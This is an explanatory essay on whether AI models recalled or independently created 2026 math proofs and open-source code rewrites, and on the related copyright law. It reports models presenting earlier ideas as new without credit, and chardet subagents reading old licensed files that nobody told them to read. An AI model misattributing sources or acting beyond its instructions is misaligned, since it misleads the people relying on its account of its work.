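Retraining a leading commercial model without one disputed paper is too expensive to be practical, so people who argued in 2026 about the origin of AI-made proofs had to rely on other evidence. They could check whether the answer was public before the model produced it and how closely the proof resembled earlier work. They depended on what the company chose to disclose for information about the model's training or its working session.

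### Problems whose answers were never public

If nobody has made a proof public, a model is unlikely to have memorised it. Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* describes First Proof, a test that eleven mathematicians built on this idea in February 2026. They chose small problems that had come up in their own research and uploaded their proofs in encrypted form. Entrants had a week to use their AI systems on the problems before the proofs became readable, just before midnight on 13 February. The encryption kept the proofs out of both web search and training data. The mathematicians had reason to be careful, because models tended to find forgotten proofs in the literature and present them as new. One proof from the start-up Axiom Math had turned out to be a literature search result that the company had misdescribed.

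According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, the models solved more than half of the ten problems. Memory of finished proofs can hardly explain that, so First Proof is good evidence that models can construct proofs. It is much weaker evidence of which sources they drew on. The problems were lemmas, small steps toward a larger theorem, which experts usually prove with published techniques. A model that solved one may have depended heavily on three or four papers from which it learned those techniques. The mathematicians chose problems that were unlikely to be in the training data, but an old paper could still have proved one of them in different terms. The systems also worked with varying autonomy, so in some cases a person's knowledge may have been one of the sources.

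Quanta also describes how, in October 2025, five mathematicians had Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which writes programs and keeps improving the ones that score well, look for card shufflings with a large value of a certain measure of complexity. It produced about 50 lines of Python. When the mathematicians worked out what the code did, they found that some sets of shufflings form high-dimensional cubes, which nobody had asked AlphaEvolve to look for. One of them said this structure had gone unnoticed for 50 years. AlphaEvolve produced the code by trying programs and measuring the results, which doesn't require a source that states the answer. Its knowledge of Python and search methods still came from people's work.

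The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model found in May 2026, is harder to classify. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that for any fixed exponent above 1, such as 1.01, the number stays below n raised to that exponent once n is large enough. The model can't have recited a disproof, since none existed. But Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes the mathematician Wood, who recognised "very similar ideas in the literature that weren't credited". Wood added that a human who had been familiar with those results and left them out would have committed "professional malpractice". Readers can see that the ideas are similar, but they can't check whether the model was familiar with the papers that contain them or depended on them.

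OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five later papers that grew out of the result, including one that disproves another well-known conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. Specialists would be unlikely to build so quickly on an argument they already had, so the combination of ideas was probably new even if the ideas themselves weren't.

A computer check doesn't help decide whether a model recalled a proof or constructed it. Developers often publish a proof in Lean, a programming language in which software verifies that every step follows from earlier ones. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out that people still have to confirm that the theorem in the file is the one they meant. Once they have, the proof is correct whatever its origin. The software checks only the finished text,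 so it accepts a recited proof as readily as an original one.

### OpenAI's ten results

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results that an internal version of its Astra model had found using about $2,000 worth of tokens in total. People then prepared the manuscripts with the same model, and the model wrote the Lean files. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), none of the files contained the word "sorry", which marks an unproved step. OpenAI at first claimed in its press release that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade".

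One result, from OpenAI's model, lowered the best known upper limit on how densely equal balls can fill a space of very many dimensions. Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies had turned the problem into a search for a function by showing that any function gives an upper limit if it and its Fourier transform (its breakdown into waves) meet certain conditions. An important step in the new result was applying the Mellin transform to these functions. For a function f, this transform adds up f(r)·r^(s−1) over all distances r for each number s.

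Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, objects in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* (2026) that OpenAI presented the step as the work's first new idea, although it appears in Section 5 of a 2016 paper that OpenAI didn't cite. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* confirms that Miller wrote the paper with a collaborator and that the step appeared there first. Miller concludes that OpenAI "surely" trained its models on the paper, and asks what else could explain the similarity.

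The use of the Mellin transform has another possible explanation. Cohn–Elkies functions depend only on the distance from the centre, and for such functions the Mellin transform reduces the complicated relation between a function and its Fourier transform to multiplication by a known factor, with s replaced by n − s in n dimensions. An expert might therefore use it unprompted, so its use is weaker evidence of dependence than an arbitrary choice would be. Miller is still very likely right that the paper was in the training data, since it has been freely available for ten years, but it remains open whether the model needed it.

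The case for credit doesn't depend on whether the model recalled the step or rediscovered it. The 2016 paper came first, and a routine literature search would have found it. Miller reports that it was the top Google result for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform" on the day before he wrote his note. The charge of misconduct needs more evidence. Miller told Scientific American that OpenAI was acting "in a deliberate way", but his own note offers two innocent or merely careless explanations, namely that OpenAI was sloppy about citations or that its model can't find the sources of what it has absorbed.

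An OpenAI spokesperson told Scientific American that the company was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper. On 16 August, Miller added to his note that he still had no reply. OpenAI had written in its announcement that claiming human authorship for an AI's proof would be a misrepresentation. It also took responsibility there for the correctness of the proofs, but did not describe how it had looked for earlier work.

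OpenAI also published the model's narration of its thinking, but that can't establish where the step came from. The passage Miller objects to shows how the model can present an old idea as new. The full log of the session would be better evidence, because it would show whether the model opened the 2016 paper or named it while working. If the model had search tools, OpenAI could repeat the attempts without them at modest cost and count how often the Mellin step appears. That would test whether the model looked the step up, but not whether it had learned it in training.

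The non-sofic group raises the question in another form. A group is a collection of reversible operations that can be performed one after another, such as the turns of a Rubik's cube. It is sofic if rearrangements of a finite set of objects can imitate any finite part of it as closely as one likes. Mikhail Gromov introduced the property in 1999, and nobody had found a group without it until OpenAI's model constructed one. The key step combined ideas from two papers, from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology, who co-wrote the 2019 paper but not the 2016 one, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

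The paper and the publicity have to be judged separately. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, told Scientific American that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit the two earlier papers in their own. He blamed "the big PR machine" for the claim that the problem had seen no progress. The two earlier papers contradict that claim, and OpenAI has since changed it. This is recombination, so the theorem is new but still owes a debt to the two papers.

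### Andreas Thom's ChatGPT sessions

Thom's later complaint was about private conversations in which he and a colleague in Dresden had spent months using ChatGPT to extend his published work with Gábor Kun. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that shortly after the August announcement he wrote to two OpenAI researchers, Mark Sellke and Sébastien Bubeck, to ask whether those conversations had entered the training data and whether the system could access them while it worked on the proof. By Thom's account, Sellke answered in one line that this had not happened.

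Thom was suspicious partly because Astra had taken the same route as he had, while most researchers favoured methods from the theory of quantum games. But the 2019 paper was public and is enough to explain the choice of route. The chats are a likely source only if the proof contains something that appears in them and in none of the published papers. Thom can check this himself, since he has his chat history and the proof is public. A match on an arbitrary choice would be strong evidence. Even if he found no match, the chats might have made the model slightly better at this kind of argument, which comparing texts can't detect.

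Sellke's answer is easier to defend on whether the system opened Thom's conversations during the run than on whether they entered training. A company can check what its system opened during a particular run. To say that a user's conversations never entered training, it has to know which conversations it used, and OpenAI removes the link to the user before training. Five weeks after Sellke's answer, OpenAI wrote about other mathematicians that it could not rule out an influence from de-identified data. Thom then called the earlier denial unjustifiably broad and, in hindsight, dishonest. OpenAI may have had particular grounds for the denial in his case, for instance if his plan was exempt from training. Thom has asked it to disclose any such grounds, and doesn't claim to have proof. As of 10 September, OpenAI had not publicly addressed his posts.

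Thom switched off training on his chats on 29 June, 33 days before the announcement. The setting doesn't apply to earlier conversations, and most of the months of work apparently came before the change. The records needed to settle the matter are therefore the terms of his account before 29 June and OpenAI's list of the data it used for Astra, including the date it stopped adding data.

### The Navier–Stokes proofs

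The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each place and time, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity, or internal friction, and f is an outside force, such as the push of a propeller. The condition ∇·u = 0 means that the fluid can't be compressed. When ν = 0, the equations become the Euler equations. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, is to determine whether a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up. A solver can prove either that blow-up never happens without an outside force (versions A and B of the official problem) or that it can happen under a smooth force (versions C and D).

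One can write down almost any velocity that becomes infinite and choose the force f to balance the equation, but f then usually becomes infinite too. For f to stay smooth, the terms that grow without limit must cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth remainder. According to Quanta Magazine, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, approached this by stacking infinitely many "layers", each a well-behaved solution with a smooth force, so that their sum blows up. By 2023 they had a blow-up for a version of the Euler equations, but adding up the layers made the force rough.

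Two projects using AI then found ways to keep the force smooth. One was by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, who worked together in a personal capacity. The other was OpenAI's.

| | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Several models, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex, over most of a year | An unreleased model, with about 10,000 agents at once on Navier–Stokes |
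| Euler equations | Blow-up with a smooth force, checked in Lean by 22 August | Blow-up with no force, after about 50 hours |
| Navier–Stokes equations | Blow-up in an easier version, not yet checked | Blow-up with a smooth force, found on 5 September after 88 hours |
| Made public | 7 September 2026 | 8 September 2026 |

By OpenAI's account, the Navier–Stokes part took about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages between agents. The company started on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It gave different groups of agents different versions of the question, from A to D, and moved more agents to Navier–Stokes once some had solved the Euler problem. The agents could run code and read a cached copy of the internet.

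The Euler results are different theorems, since one has a force and the other doesn't, and Bubeck told reporters that the methods were totally different too. For Navier–Stokes, Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that Bubeck accepted that OpenAI's proof follows a method similar to the pair's. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the approaches "appear to be different". Both statements can be true if the two proofs share an overall strategy but carry it out differently.

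The shared strategy is weak evidence that either project drew on the other, because it came from public work. Credit for that strategy is the least disputed part of the affair. Quanta reports that both teams relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official statement of the problem, called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster said that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal.

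Buckmaster's complaint about his own work is narrower than many reports suggested. He and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project, and he asked Bubeck whether the model had been trained on those sessions or could read them. Scientific American relays his account that Bubeck denied any access to the sessions but would not answer about training. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an unsigned analysis by a Belgian researcher, stresses that Buckmaster also wrote that he had not seen OpenAI's proof, did not know whether it drew on his data, and was not accusing anyone of using that data.

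OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, or that anyone accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It called an influence through training on de-identified data unlikely but did not rule it out. The dates allow for such an influence, because OpenAI began training the new model on 28 August, six days after the pair had checked their Euler proof. Buckmaster drew attention to that date in a later post, which eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) reproduces. A day later, OpenAI said that one mathematician's prompts from the previous two months could have had no influence. That period includes the August breakthrough, but the statement as worded does not cover older sessions or those of the other mathematician.

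Even if some drafts reached the training data, the proof may not have depended on them, although drafts pasted in repeatedly over months could leave a stronger trace than a single copy. The most useful test would be to compare OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof with the pair's unpublished drafts on the easier version, looking for shared choices that the mathematics doesn't force and that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa never published. The pair could do this without retraining a model or getting OpenAI's cooperation, since they have the drafts and the proof is public.

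The rumour is another kind of influence. Altman confirmed that OpenAI tried the problem because of it, so without the rumour there would have been no proof on 5 September. A competitor who hears that a problem has been solved learns that it is worth trying, even without learning how it was solved. The unsigned analysis also raises the question of whether OpenAI learned from the rumour which direction to try. The company's account gives some reason to doubt this. According to OpenAI, the rumour named no method, and versions C and D, which allow a force, are in the public official problem. Buckmaster had also written to a mathematician at OpenAI on 3 September, while the agents were running, to correct the rumour. If OpenAI released its prompts, readers could see whether anything changed after that.

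Bubeck's public reply dealt mostly with the private talks before publication. Buckmaster says that Bubeck wanted Alpöge removed from authorship and asked why Buckmaster would ruin his career by going public. In TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck says he never asked to remove Alpöge from the pair's own work, but thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's proof. He apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career. TNW had not independently confirmed either account.

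The disagreement over how much people contributed is more relevant to provenance. Bubeck had told Alpöge that there was "very little human input", and he says nobody on OpenAI's team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics. But OpenAI's own write-up describes a good deal of human direction. People chose which problems to try and when to shift agents between them, and they used Codex to pass the best insights from one group to another. The agents may still have done all the mathematics, but "the model was given the problem" is an incomplete history of the proof.

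TNW lists the facts that would settle the question about data: which products and plans the pair used, whether their sessions were eligible for training, and what the agents' logs contain. The date of the cached internet copy is also needed. If OpenAI made the copy before 7 September, it can't have included the pair's published papers, but it may well have included those of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and the logs would show whether the agents read them. A denial without the logs would be limited evidence, since OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company's monitoring systems used to run only on released products, not during evaluations.

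The force also affects what anyone can take credit for. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls the force a controversial loophole, because many experts had imagined the problem without one, and nobody knows whether the method works without it. OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

### Claude's elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + Ax + B. Mathematicians study its rational points, where x and y are both fractions. Simple geometric steps generate new rational points from known ones. The curve's rank is the number of independent starting points needed, along with a finite set of special points, to generate them all. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, and for decades number theorists have competed to find curves with higher ranks.

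Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun held the record rank of 29 from 2024. The Simons Collaboration's *Record breaking elliptic curve!* (2024) explains that their method starts with a surface containing a family of elliptic curves, each with at least 17 independent points. A numerical sieve picks out the promising curves, and the computer searches those for more points. The record curve had 12 more. Elkies's paper on the surface, *An elliptic K3 surface X/Q(t) with Mordell-Weil rank 17, I* (2026), states that as far as he knew, every curve of rank above 24 had come from this surface until AI systems began finding them in the summer of 2026.

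On 20 August 2026, someone using the name "ranksunbounded" posted an elliptic curve of rank at least 30 to a public leaderboard. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank* credits it to Claude, with Alpöge and Ava Howell. A curve of rank at least 31 from the same team followed three days later. Bischoff, in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*, reports that they used an internal version of Claude and a relatively simple prompt. Epoch AI had included the problem in its collection of challenges, hoping that an AI would need "a useful new idea" to solve it. Whether Claude had one depends on the method, which Alpöge and Howell had not revealed when Elkies wrote his paper.

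The mathematician Álvaro Lozano-Robledo complained in a video that someone else had to "reverse engineer the examples found by Claude" to show that they exploited the work of Elkies and Klagsbrun. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon account, quoted the remark on 15 October under the words "Credit where it's due, please".

Elkies's paper reports that the curves of rank 30 and 31 are not in his family, but this rules out only that Claude searched the same family. The method of taking a family with many points built in, sieving it and searching the best candidates works with other families too, and Elkies and Klagsbrun had published their version of it. Using that method on a new family would be a contribution by Claude, but Claude would still owe them credit for the method. Lozano-Robledo alleges a similarity of method, which can't be determined from the posted result because it contains only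 an equation and a list of points.

The Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard's *curve #273* gives the equation and 30 independent points, which anyone can use to confirm that the rank is at least 30. Someone who suspects that the curve belongs to a particular family can also test this. If it does, that is good evidence of how Claude found the curve, but it doesn't show whether Claude learned the method in training, looked it up, or received it from two people who know the field well.

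Humans have since retaken the record. Ritik Jain and Samuel Li found more curves of rank at least 31, and on 17 October theHigherGeometer reported one of rank at least 32 by Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li. *Elliptic curve rank growth in multi-quadratic extensions* (2026) lists a rank-30 curve by Elkies and Klagsbrun and dates it to 2025. If that date is right, they had one before Claude did but hadn't published it, which would fit Elkies's description of Claude's curve as the first *published* example.

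Alpöge and Howell could answer the complaint by releasing their prompt, the transcript and the search code, which would show whether Claude cited or opened the earlier papers. In August, Anthropic published detailed transcripts of Claude's work alongside the proof of a different mathematical result.

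## Independent creation and AI rewrites of open-source programs

Mathematicians have no settled rule for deciding whether a model recalled a proof or worked it out, but courts have long had to decide the same question about people. The closest legal concept to a model working something out itself is independent creation. Someone who writes a program very similar to an earlier one without copying it does not infringe its copyright. Patent law is stricter, and a patent applies even to people who arrive at the invention on their own.

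### What counts as copying a program

Copyright protects expression, the particular way an author carries out an idea, but not the idea itself. The Free Software Foundation Europe's guide *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026) uses *The Lion King* as its example. Nobody can own the idea of lions loosely performing *Hamlet*, but copyright covers the film. Anyone may use the date routine's method of finding out a date's format before converting it, and probably also its rule that puts two-digit years below 43 in this century. Copyright protects the author's thirty lines to the extent that the author had real choices in writing them.

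Authors rarely have a witness to copying, so courts usually infer it from access and similarity. Access means the accused had a reasonable opportunity to see the work. The similarity must be greater than chance or the task itself would explain. The accused can respond with evidence of independent creation, such as dated drafts.

Copying infringes copyright only if the copied material includes a substantial amount of protected expression. The date routine's arbitrary cutoff of 43 may help show that someone copied, but taking that rule alone may not infringe.

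Many American courts compare programs by a test from *Computer Associates v. Altai*, decided on appeal in 1992. A programmer had brought Computer Associates' source code with him to Altai and used it for about 30% of a program. When Altai's managers found out, they had eight other programmers rewrite those parts without seeing the code. Altai paid damages for the first version, but the court found that the rewritten one did not infringe. Its test has three steps:

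1. Abstraction: describe the program at several levels, from its overall purpose through its structure down to individual lines.
2. Filtration: remove whatever copyright does not protect at each level, such as ideas, steps that efficiency dictates, and features that outside standards impose.
3. Comparison: compare what is left with the other program.

For the date routine, filtration would remove the opening format check and the standard form of the output. It would leave the misspelt comment and any unusual arrangement of the code that the task did not require.

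Altai's rewrite resembled a clean room, in which one team studies the original and writes a specification, and a second team writes the new program from the specification alone. Compaq used this procedure in 1982 to clone the IBM BIOS, the built-in software that starts a PC (Willison, 2026, *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*). Because the second team has no access to the original, any remaining similarity must come from the specification or the task. The law doesn't require a clean room, but using one produces evidence in advance of a lawsuit.

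### Can a model serve as a clean room?

A coding agent can play the second team, working from a specification in an empty folder. Critics reply that the agent has already seen the original. Their argument has three premises:

1. The developer trained the model on the original program.
2. Training gives the model access to the program.
3. Access together with similarity shows copying.

Outsiders often can't prove that a closed model was trained on a particular program, since membership tests miss most single documents. This objection is weak when the program is public and popular, but much stronger for proprietary software. *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026) discusses ArtCraft, a set of open-source programs that a developer reportedly built with Claude to replace seven Adobe products, including Photoshop. The project's stated sources are published specifications and observation of how Adobe's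 programs behave. Adobe has mostly kept its source code private, so Claude probably had little of it to learn from. The argument from training data therefore helps developers who published their code more than companies that kept theirs private.

It is harder to say whether training counts as access. A model retains little of its training text exactly, so training on a program doesn't prove that the model retained it. But access concerns the opportunity to copy, and people can copy without remembering. In 1976 an American court found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied the tune of an earlier song, "He's So Fine", in "My Sweet Lord". If forgetting did not excuse Harrison, a model's incomplete memory is a poor reason to deny that it had access. The model's memory is still relevant to how likely copying was, because a program it can barely describe is a less plausible source than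 one it can recite.

Similarity can also come from the task. A replacement for an existing library has to offer the same function names and usually relies on the same outside packages. Moumoula and colleagues studied 54 rewrites of six copyleft Python projects by AI agents. The rewrites kept on average 54% of the originals' outside packages and 48% of a set of distinctive details, such as unusual strings, numbers and settings. Unrelated projects shared far fewer. But when the researchers wrote their own versions of each project from a description and its tests, those often shared as much with the originals as the rewrites did. Neither measure distinguished the two groups better than chance, so this overlap was not good evidence of copying.

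The first two premises show that a model trained on a program isn't a clean room for it, but not that the model's rewrite infringes. Infringement also requires similarity in protected expression, and without that similarity the third premise doesn't apply.

A programmer who once read the code is in much the same position. This person isn't a clean-room engineer but may still write a competing program, which a court would compare with the original. Chris Lattner, who built the C compiler Clang, says in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) that he learned from its older rival GCC. A model differs from such a programmer in two relevant ways. It can sometimes reproduce long passages that few people could memorise, and it can't always tell whether its code resembles code from its training, as Claude warned in its answer to Guadamuz. The comparison therefore supports judging a model's output as one would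 judge a person's, but searching it more thoroughly for copied passages.

### The chardet dispute

Chardet is a Python library that detects which character encoding a text uses, so that it displays correctly. Mark Pilgrim wrote it in 2006 by translating Mozilla's C++ code, and released it under the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL), a milder copyleft licence. Dan Blanchard has maintained it since 2012. In early March 2026 he released version 7.0.0 under the permissive MIT licence. Claude had written this version in five days under his direction. In his account of the rewrite, Blanchard writes that the LGPL kept chardet out of Python's standard library in 2015 and that he had wanted to fix this ever since.

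Pilgrim objected that the maintainers had no right to change the licence. In the message that Willison reproduces, he called the claim of a complete rewrite "irrelevant", because the maintainers had "ample exposure" to the old code. Blanchard admitted that he had not used a clean room, but argued that a clean room is only a way to ensure that new code isn't derived from old code, and that he could show by measurement that the rewrite wasn't.

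| Comparison of version 7.0.0 with 6.0.0 | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| JPlag (matches the order of code symbols, ignoring names) | 0.04% | 1.30% |
| Copydetect (compares fingerprints file by file) | 3.30% | 59.21% |

JPlag's average is weaker evidence than it looks because version 6.0.0 has about 293,000 lines, most of them generated tables, and version 7.0.0 has about 4,000. Even if the whole new program had been copied, it would match only a tiny part of the old one. The highest figure avoids this problem because it measures the overlap as a share of the smaller program. It comes from three matches totalling 47 tokens, which Blanchard prints in full: import statements, the setup of a command-line tool, and two unrelated lists of short values. Copydetect's 59% is for a three-line file that starts the program and looks much the same in any Python package.

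He also reports that git blame, a tool that shows who last changed each line, attributes no line of the new version to Pilgrim. That is weak evidence of who wrote the code, since the tool attributes all 3,931 lines to Blanchard although Claude wrote them. Git blame can also search for copied lines, but it would miss lines that had been rewritten.

#### What the model was shown

Blanchard first told Pilgrim that he had started in an empty repository with no access to the old source tree. He later went through the transcripts and published a log showing that Claude had read old files in several sessions.

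| Date | What Claude read | How it happened |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February | Nothing; a subagent (a helper session) tried to list the old files | Blanchard refused permission |
| 25 February | Three files on encodings, languages and training data | He told Claude to use them; he had written nearly all of their contents |
| 26 February | The file that defines the public functions of versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | He had asked for a speed comparison with old versions |
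| 27 February | All 567 lines of the old main detector file | Subagents fetched it without being told to |

The last entry is the most serious. Blanchard says that Claude had finished the detection engine two days earlier and was then making the new version accept the old one's settings. Git blame attributes 510 of the 567 lines to Blanchard and 32 to Pilgrim, though it credits each line to whoever edited it last. According to the log, Claude never opened the files that did the detecting in the old version.

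One of the overlaps that Copydetect found is a table that maps some encodings to close relatives, such as ASCII to Windows-1252. Blanchard argues that anyone could compile the table independently from published standards. But according to his log, the subagents extracted the old version's table of encoding names from the detector file, and this appears to be the same table. If so, Claude copied it. The copying may still be lawful, because the table consists largely of facts that the new version needs in order to behave like the old one.

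Claude had also learned about chardet in training. Blanchard asked it to describe the old design without files or web access, and it explained in detail how the program tests each byte against tables of valid sequences. But it got the class hierarchy wrong, left out several components and invented names for three states that are unnamed in the code. Despite these errors, Claude knew the old design well enough to imitate it, and instructions not to use LGPL code can't remove that knowledge.

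#### How much the similarity scores prove

Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, gives the main reason for doubting the measurements. If a model translated chardet into Lisp, a very different language, a similarity checker would find almost nothing in common between the two versions, but most people would agree the Lisp version was derived from the original.

Moumoula and colleagues tested this concern by leaving the original in the agent's workspace, with full access, and asking for a ground-up rewrite. Of the 54 results, 42 scored below 25% on JPlag, including six below 5%. Scores also varied widely between runs. The same agent received the same prompt three times for each project, and in 7 of 18 sets the three scores fell on both sides of 25%. Someone who wants a low score can therefore repeat the rewrite until they get one. There is no sign that Blanchard did this, and his score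 is lower than most of theirs, but a low score alone can't establish that his code is independent.

Better detection tools still can't reliably tell AI rewrites from independently written programs. In *Launder-Bench*, Hu, Pu and colleagues (2026) had an agent turn real projects into specifications and tests, hid the source, and had the agent rebuild each program from the specifications. They then tested whether detection tools could distinguish these rewrites from independent programs of the same kind. The best tool that could process every project had an AUC of 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. It ranked the true source first among 20 candidates in 22% of cases, but in only 1% of cases did the match also score higher than independent programs did.

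These experiments measure provenance, but a court would ask how much protected expression survived. A rewrite can be traceable to a program and keep none of its protected expression. A close translation keeps the original's detailed structure, so the most relevant evidence in the chardet case is how the two designs compare. The old version ran dozens of "probers" side by side, each testing one encoding and keeping a running confidence score. The new one passes the text through twelve stages in order, and each stage either settles the answer or narrows the list of candidates. Blanchard notes that separately written detectors from Mozilla, Google and IBM share its general techniques, such as ruling out encodings for which the bytes are invalid. The task itself is therefore a plausible source of those techniques, although IBM's detector and chardet were both inspired by the same Mozilla paper.

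Richard Fontana, a co-author of version 3 of the GPL and LGPL, saw no basis for requiring the LGPL, because nobody had identified protected material from earlier versions in the new one. The open-source lawyer Meeker, in *The Chardet Controversy*, thinks this is probably right. The evidence so far favours Pilgrim on the question of exposure to the earlier code, but it favours Blanchard on infringement, and only infringement would oblige him to keep the old licence. However, Blanchard made the comparison of designs himself. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports open-source projects, is preparing a separate analysis led by bkuhn, who expects it to take a long time and advises anyone using chardet commercially to call a lawyer.

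Much of the anger was about the name. Corbet suggests that a new module called "detectchar" with the same functions would have drawn far less criticism. Blanchard kept the name so that users would get the faster version without having to switch. This gave the rewrite chardet's 130 million monthly downloads, an audience built by earlier contributors as well as by his own twelve years of work. Copyright in the old code doesn't determine who may use the name.

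### Claude's C compiler

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. In February 2026, Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described how he had 16 Claude agents write one for the C language. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of Rust code for just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working Linux kernel.

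Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, called this a clean-room implementation because Claude had no internet access. Claude couldn't look up code online, but it could still have drawn on what it learned in training. The agents also checked their work with GCC, a long-established open-source compiler. They compiled most of the kernel with GCC and the rest with their own compiler, so if the kernel failed, the fault was in the part their compiler had built. Running GCC this way doesn't reveal its source code.

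The agents may not have been fully isolated from other compilers' source code. antirez, a programmer who commented on the project, approved of keeping them away from it. But the project's page, Anthropic's *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, lists TCC, another C compiler, among the programs that Claude's compiler can build. To test that, someone had to supply TCC's source code. Anyone with the logs could check whether the agents read it for ideas.

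Lattner examined the code and concluded that GCC and LLVM, the compiler framework that Clang uses, were clearly in the training data, and that Claude had "effectively translated large swaths of them into Rust". The compiler's internal language has an instruction called GetElementPtr, LLVM's distinctive name for an address calculation. This is good evidence that the design drew on LLVM or on writing about it, but it doesn't show that Claude translated whole files. Lattner gives no line-by-line comparison. He also reports that others found standard headers and utility code closely resembling existing versions. Headers declare functions whose names and types other programs depend on, so some of that resemblance is unavoidable.

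The compiler's mistakes are some evidence against close translation. Regehr (2026), a compiler researcher, found 11 bugs by testing the compiler on random programs. Most were errors someone might make by implementing C without reading its standard carefully, and he didn't think his group had ever found similar ones in GCC. A faithful translation of GCC would probably have avoided them. He also observed that current models translate concepts well between programming languages, which is consistent with the compiler borrowing ideas from GCC and LLVM but not their detailed code.

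Copyright allows that kind of borrowing, and Lattner finds criticism of it "ridiculous" because he learned the same way. But "clean room" is the wrong label for this project, because Claude's training data almost certainly included several C compilers. Compaq's clean-room programmers had never seen the original.

### Who owns the rewritten code?

A licence works only if someone owns the code, because only the owner can grant the permission it gives. According to FSFE, the US Copyright Office and most EU member states hold that only a human can be an author, and that copyright covers only the human's creative contribution to AI-assisted work. The Copyright Office does not consider prompts alone enough, though it may protect a person's edits or arrangement of the output. By contrast, British and Irish statutes treat the person who arranged for a computer to generate a work as its author.

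For a rewrite like chardet 7, whose licence changed from the LGPL to MIT, the outcome depends on two separate questions.

| Does protected code from the old version survive? | Did a person contribute enough of the new expression? | Who holds rights | Effect on the MIT licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The old authors in what survives, the rewriter in the new parts | Cannot replace the LGPL |
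| Yes | No | The old authors in what survives | Cannot replace the LGPL, and the rewriter has nothing to license |
| No | Yes | The rewriter, in that contribution | Valid for that contribution |
| No | No | Nobody | Unenforceable; anyone may use the code and drop the notice |

Blanchard says he wanted Claude to write the code so that it would not follow his long memory of the old version. But the less of the code he wrote himself, the less of it he can own. He wrote the requirements, directed the design and reviewed the results, though much of that may count as ideas, which copyright does not protect. He later moved chardet from MIT to 0BSD, which does not even require users to keep a notice, so it matters little whether he owns the code. As Meeker points out, this doesn't answer Pilgrim's complaint, because whether old code survives is a separate question from who owns the new code.

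The C compiler is a clearer case of code that may have no owner. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote all the code and all but one paragraph of the documentation, and a person wrote test cases. Under the American view, the compiler could well be in the public domain, apart from any copied material.

If code turns out to have no owner, authors who want copyleft lose more than those who choose permissive terms. An MIT author loses the right to require a notice, while a GPL author can no longer make others share their changes, because anyone may build unowned code into a closed product.

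A stricter licence doesn't solve the problem of rewrites either. In November 2026 Asahi Linux, which makes Linux run on Apple's own processors, moved its code from MIT to the GPL after finding what it regarded as licence laundering with the help of a language model (Slashdot, *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL*, 2026). The GPL gives the project stronger rights against people who copy its code, but someone whose rewrite contains none of that code's protected expression doesn't need a licence from the project.

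## What copyright law and open-source licences require

A licence matters only when someone does what copyright reserves to the author, such as copying, adapting or distributing the code. If the law allows the act without the author's permission, the licence's conditions don't apply. A developer that trains a model on the date routine copies the file onto its own machines at least once, so a dispute can begin with the training, before any user asks the model for a routine.

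### Does training need permission?

In the United States the answer depends on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without consent. Judges weigh four things: the purpose of the copying, especially whether it is "transformative" (puts the work to a new purpose); how creative the work is; how much of it the defendant took; and how the copying affects the market for the work.

Two federal judges in San Francisco applied these factors to language models within days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic for training Claude on their books. The company had bought and scanned some books and downloaded millions of others from pirate sites. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports that Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. The authors had not claimed that Claude gave users copies of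 their books, and Alsup noted that such a claim would have made it a different case. His ruling therefore doesn't cover a model that reproduces the date routine.

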